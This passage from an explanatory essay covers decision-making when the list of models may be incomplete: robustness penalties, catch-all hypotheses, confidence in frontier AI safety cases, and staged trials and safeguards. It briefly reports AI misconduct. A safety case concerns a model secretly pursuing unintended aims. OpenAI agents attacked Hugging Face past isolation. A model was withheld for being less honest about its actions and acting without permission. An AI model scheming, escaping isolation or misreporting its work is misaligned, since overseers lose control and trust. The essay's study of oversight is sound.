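| 50 | 8.4% | 0.81 | 5.33 | 6.14 | Sure 8 |

The decision-maker switches at a $\lambda$ of about 99, but the theory doesn't specify which $\lambda$ to use. They have to choose it themselves, with the stakes in mind. If every payoff doubles, the sure payoff becomes 16, while the gamble is worth only 12.28 at $\lambda = 100$. Someone who accepted the original gamble at that $\lambda$ would therefore refuse the doubled one.

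A more serious limit is that the rule protects people who have underestimated a danger, but not people who have overlooked it entirely. Its penalty is infinite for any distribution that allows an outcome the listed models rule out, so if the single model gives the loss a probability of zero, the gamble is worth exactly 10 at every value of $\lambda$.

### Is the deeper doubt just a longer list?

Some Bayesians think doubt about the whole list needs no special treatment. If analysts suspect something is missing, they can add it to the list and give it a probability, as the hospital did once the nurse mentioned patients who live alone. Yao and colleagues say the ideal is one larger model containing all the candidates, and they recommend stacking partly because the larger model takes so much effort to build.

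Bayesians can also point out that choices imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Anyone who prefers the sure 8 is acting as if the chance of losing were above 1.8 per cent, the point at which the gamble's average falls to 8. Even the rule with $\lambda$ fits this view when there is only one model, because it ranks actions exactly as if the person choosing trusted the model completely and particularly disliked large losses. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the theory to include a Bayesian formulation.

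Any list of hypotheses can be made complete by adding what philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*, which is that none of the others is true. The catch-all is difficult to use because updating its probability with Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable the data would be if it were true, and "something else" makes no predictions.

The earlier gambler thought a coin must land heads either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Suppose he now reserves 1 per cent probability for a catch-all and splits the rest equally between those two rates. He must define the catch-all before he can calculate with it, so he takes it to mean some other fixed rate, with all rates equally likely. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, its probability has risen only to about 2 per cent. After 500 heads in 1,000, the odds in its favour are more than 500,000 to one, and he has corrected his first mistake. But if the coin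 had strictly alternated between heads and tails, he would still treat each toss as about even, when he could have predicted every one. By defining the catch-all, he turned it into another listed model, which also leaves possibilities out.

Scientists have faced the same difficulty with real theories. Ord and colleagues recount how Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at between 20 and 40 million years. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. Kelvin could have reserved 5 per cent of his probability for an unknown heat source, but he would have had no way to say how much heat it gave off or what age to expect. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. He calls these theories *unconceived alternatives*. Fauriat goes further and argues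 that doubt about a frame differs in kind from other doubt, because any formal treatment of it is itself a new frame.

A Bayesian can reply that choosing an action requires less information than learning from data. Ord and colleagues' formula uses a complete list of two possibilities, that an argument is sound or that it is flawed. For the flawed case, it needs only a rough chance of harm, and they show that very crude numbers are enough to change a decision. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. If there were a 90 per cent chance that this reasoning was wrong, the estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

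The Bayesians seem right about how to make decisions, though their critics seem right about how people learn. Reserving some probability for unlisted possibilities can make a person suitably cautious, but it can't show them what to investigate, and more data of the same kind won't reveal what those possibilities are. The hospital could have set aside 10 per cent for "something else" on the first day and still not have added the question to its discharge form until the nurse spoke. If that counts as a difference in kind, then doubt about the whole list of models differs in kind from doubt about which listed model is right.

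### How much confidence a safety case can claim

Developers of the most capable AI systems face this problem when they argue that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

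Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how sure one would have to be of each part of such an argument. They took a small piece of a case that an AI system could not help criminals carry out cyberattacks. It had seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, each part needed 99.3 per cent:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.952.$$

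If confidence in one part of the argument drops to 80 per cent and the other six parts stay at 99.3, confidence in the whole argument falls to 77 per cent. With 50 parts, all at 99.3, it would be only 70 per cent. The multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, and Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence. They doubt that anyone can justify 99.3 per cent for a part that concerns uncertain future events. They found it hard to assign numbers, but thought that trying improved the argument.

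Multiplying also covers only the parts that somebody wrote down. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what this can leave out. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good as the most skilled humans at hiding its actions. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

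They looked for severe harm that had needed no hiding and found two examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which for financial harm was more than $1 billion in losses from one incident. Knight Capital's loss was below that, but the CrowdStrike crash caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. One good counterexample is enough to weaken the premise, though it doesn't show that Gemini could have done anything similar.

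The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also objected that the case did not include the conditions that would make it invalid, even though developers deliberately improve some of the abilities it lists as missing. The reviewers worked mainly from published documents and had little contact with Google DeepMind, so the company may have had answers that it did not publish. They praised the company for publishing the argument, which they could not otherwise have tested.

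Two other papers suggest ways to keep a safety case up to date. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording every doubt about the argument and the assumptions used to judge that doubt, so that reviewers know to reopen the question when circumstances change. It also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look rigorous. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) would revise these figures while the system is running. This can lower confidence in a written premise, but somebody still has to notice the premises that were never written down.

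### Acting before the list is complete

People can sometimes limit the damage from a fault without knowing what it is. One way is a small trial that they can reverse. Suppose a launch gains 10 if a system works and loses 100 if it has some unknown fault, with probability $h$. Trying it first on a tenth of the users cuts the possible loss to 10, and the delay costs 1. The trial is worthwhile when

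$$90h > 1 - h,$$

which means when $h$ is above about 1.1 per cent. This holds only if the fault appears during the trial and someone then stops the launch. Robodebt's pilots revealed that most people did not make contact, and the department went ahead anyway.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A trial like this is useful because it can produce evidence that nobody thought to ask for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered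 evidence from smaller ones, though small runs are a weaker test if the danger appears only at full size.

Safety margins help when people know which quantity might be wrong but not why. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion reached 15 megatons because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a fisherman. Planning for twice the highest prediction would have covered the size of the explosion even if nobody had suspected the lithium. A margin can't help if the designers have overlooked the quantity. For example, if a hospital's scores leave out loneliness, visiting twice as many patients with high scores may still miss lonely patients whose scores are low.

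Several layers of protection provide another kind of margin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company no longer relies only on isolating its models from the internet, because its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July showed that isolation can fail. It now also monitors most uses of its most advanced models. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will all miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but extra layers don't help against a single trick that defeats all of them.

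Human review is most useful when the reviewers know something the system's designers don't, or have a reason to look for it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, someone from another team must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team must respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. The company must also have a plan to pause all related training immediately if a new finding might invalidate the case. Help Net Security describes a similar rule, under which teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule leads to a pause even if nobody can explain the alert, whereas a robot in the off-switch game that is sure of its objective would carry on.

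OpenAI was still implementing these guidelines when it published them, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts they would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

The last option is to refuse to build or release the system. OpenAI decided against releasing its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company had thought to test for those faults. Refusing is harder to justify when nobody can name the fault, and people who refused every action that could conceivably lead to disaster would do nothing. Ord and colleagues answer this objection with the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to destroy the world,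 and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out.

They don't cancel when there is a plausible route to a large loss and no safe way to try the system first. Even then, *Big Bang, Low Bar* treats doing nothing as an option that needs the same scrutiny as any other. For instance, Amsterdam's alternative to Smart Check was also biased.
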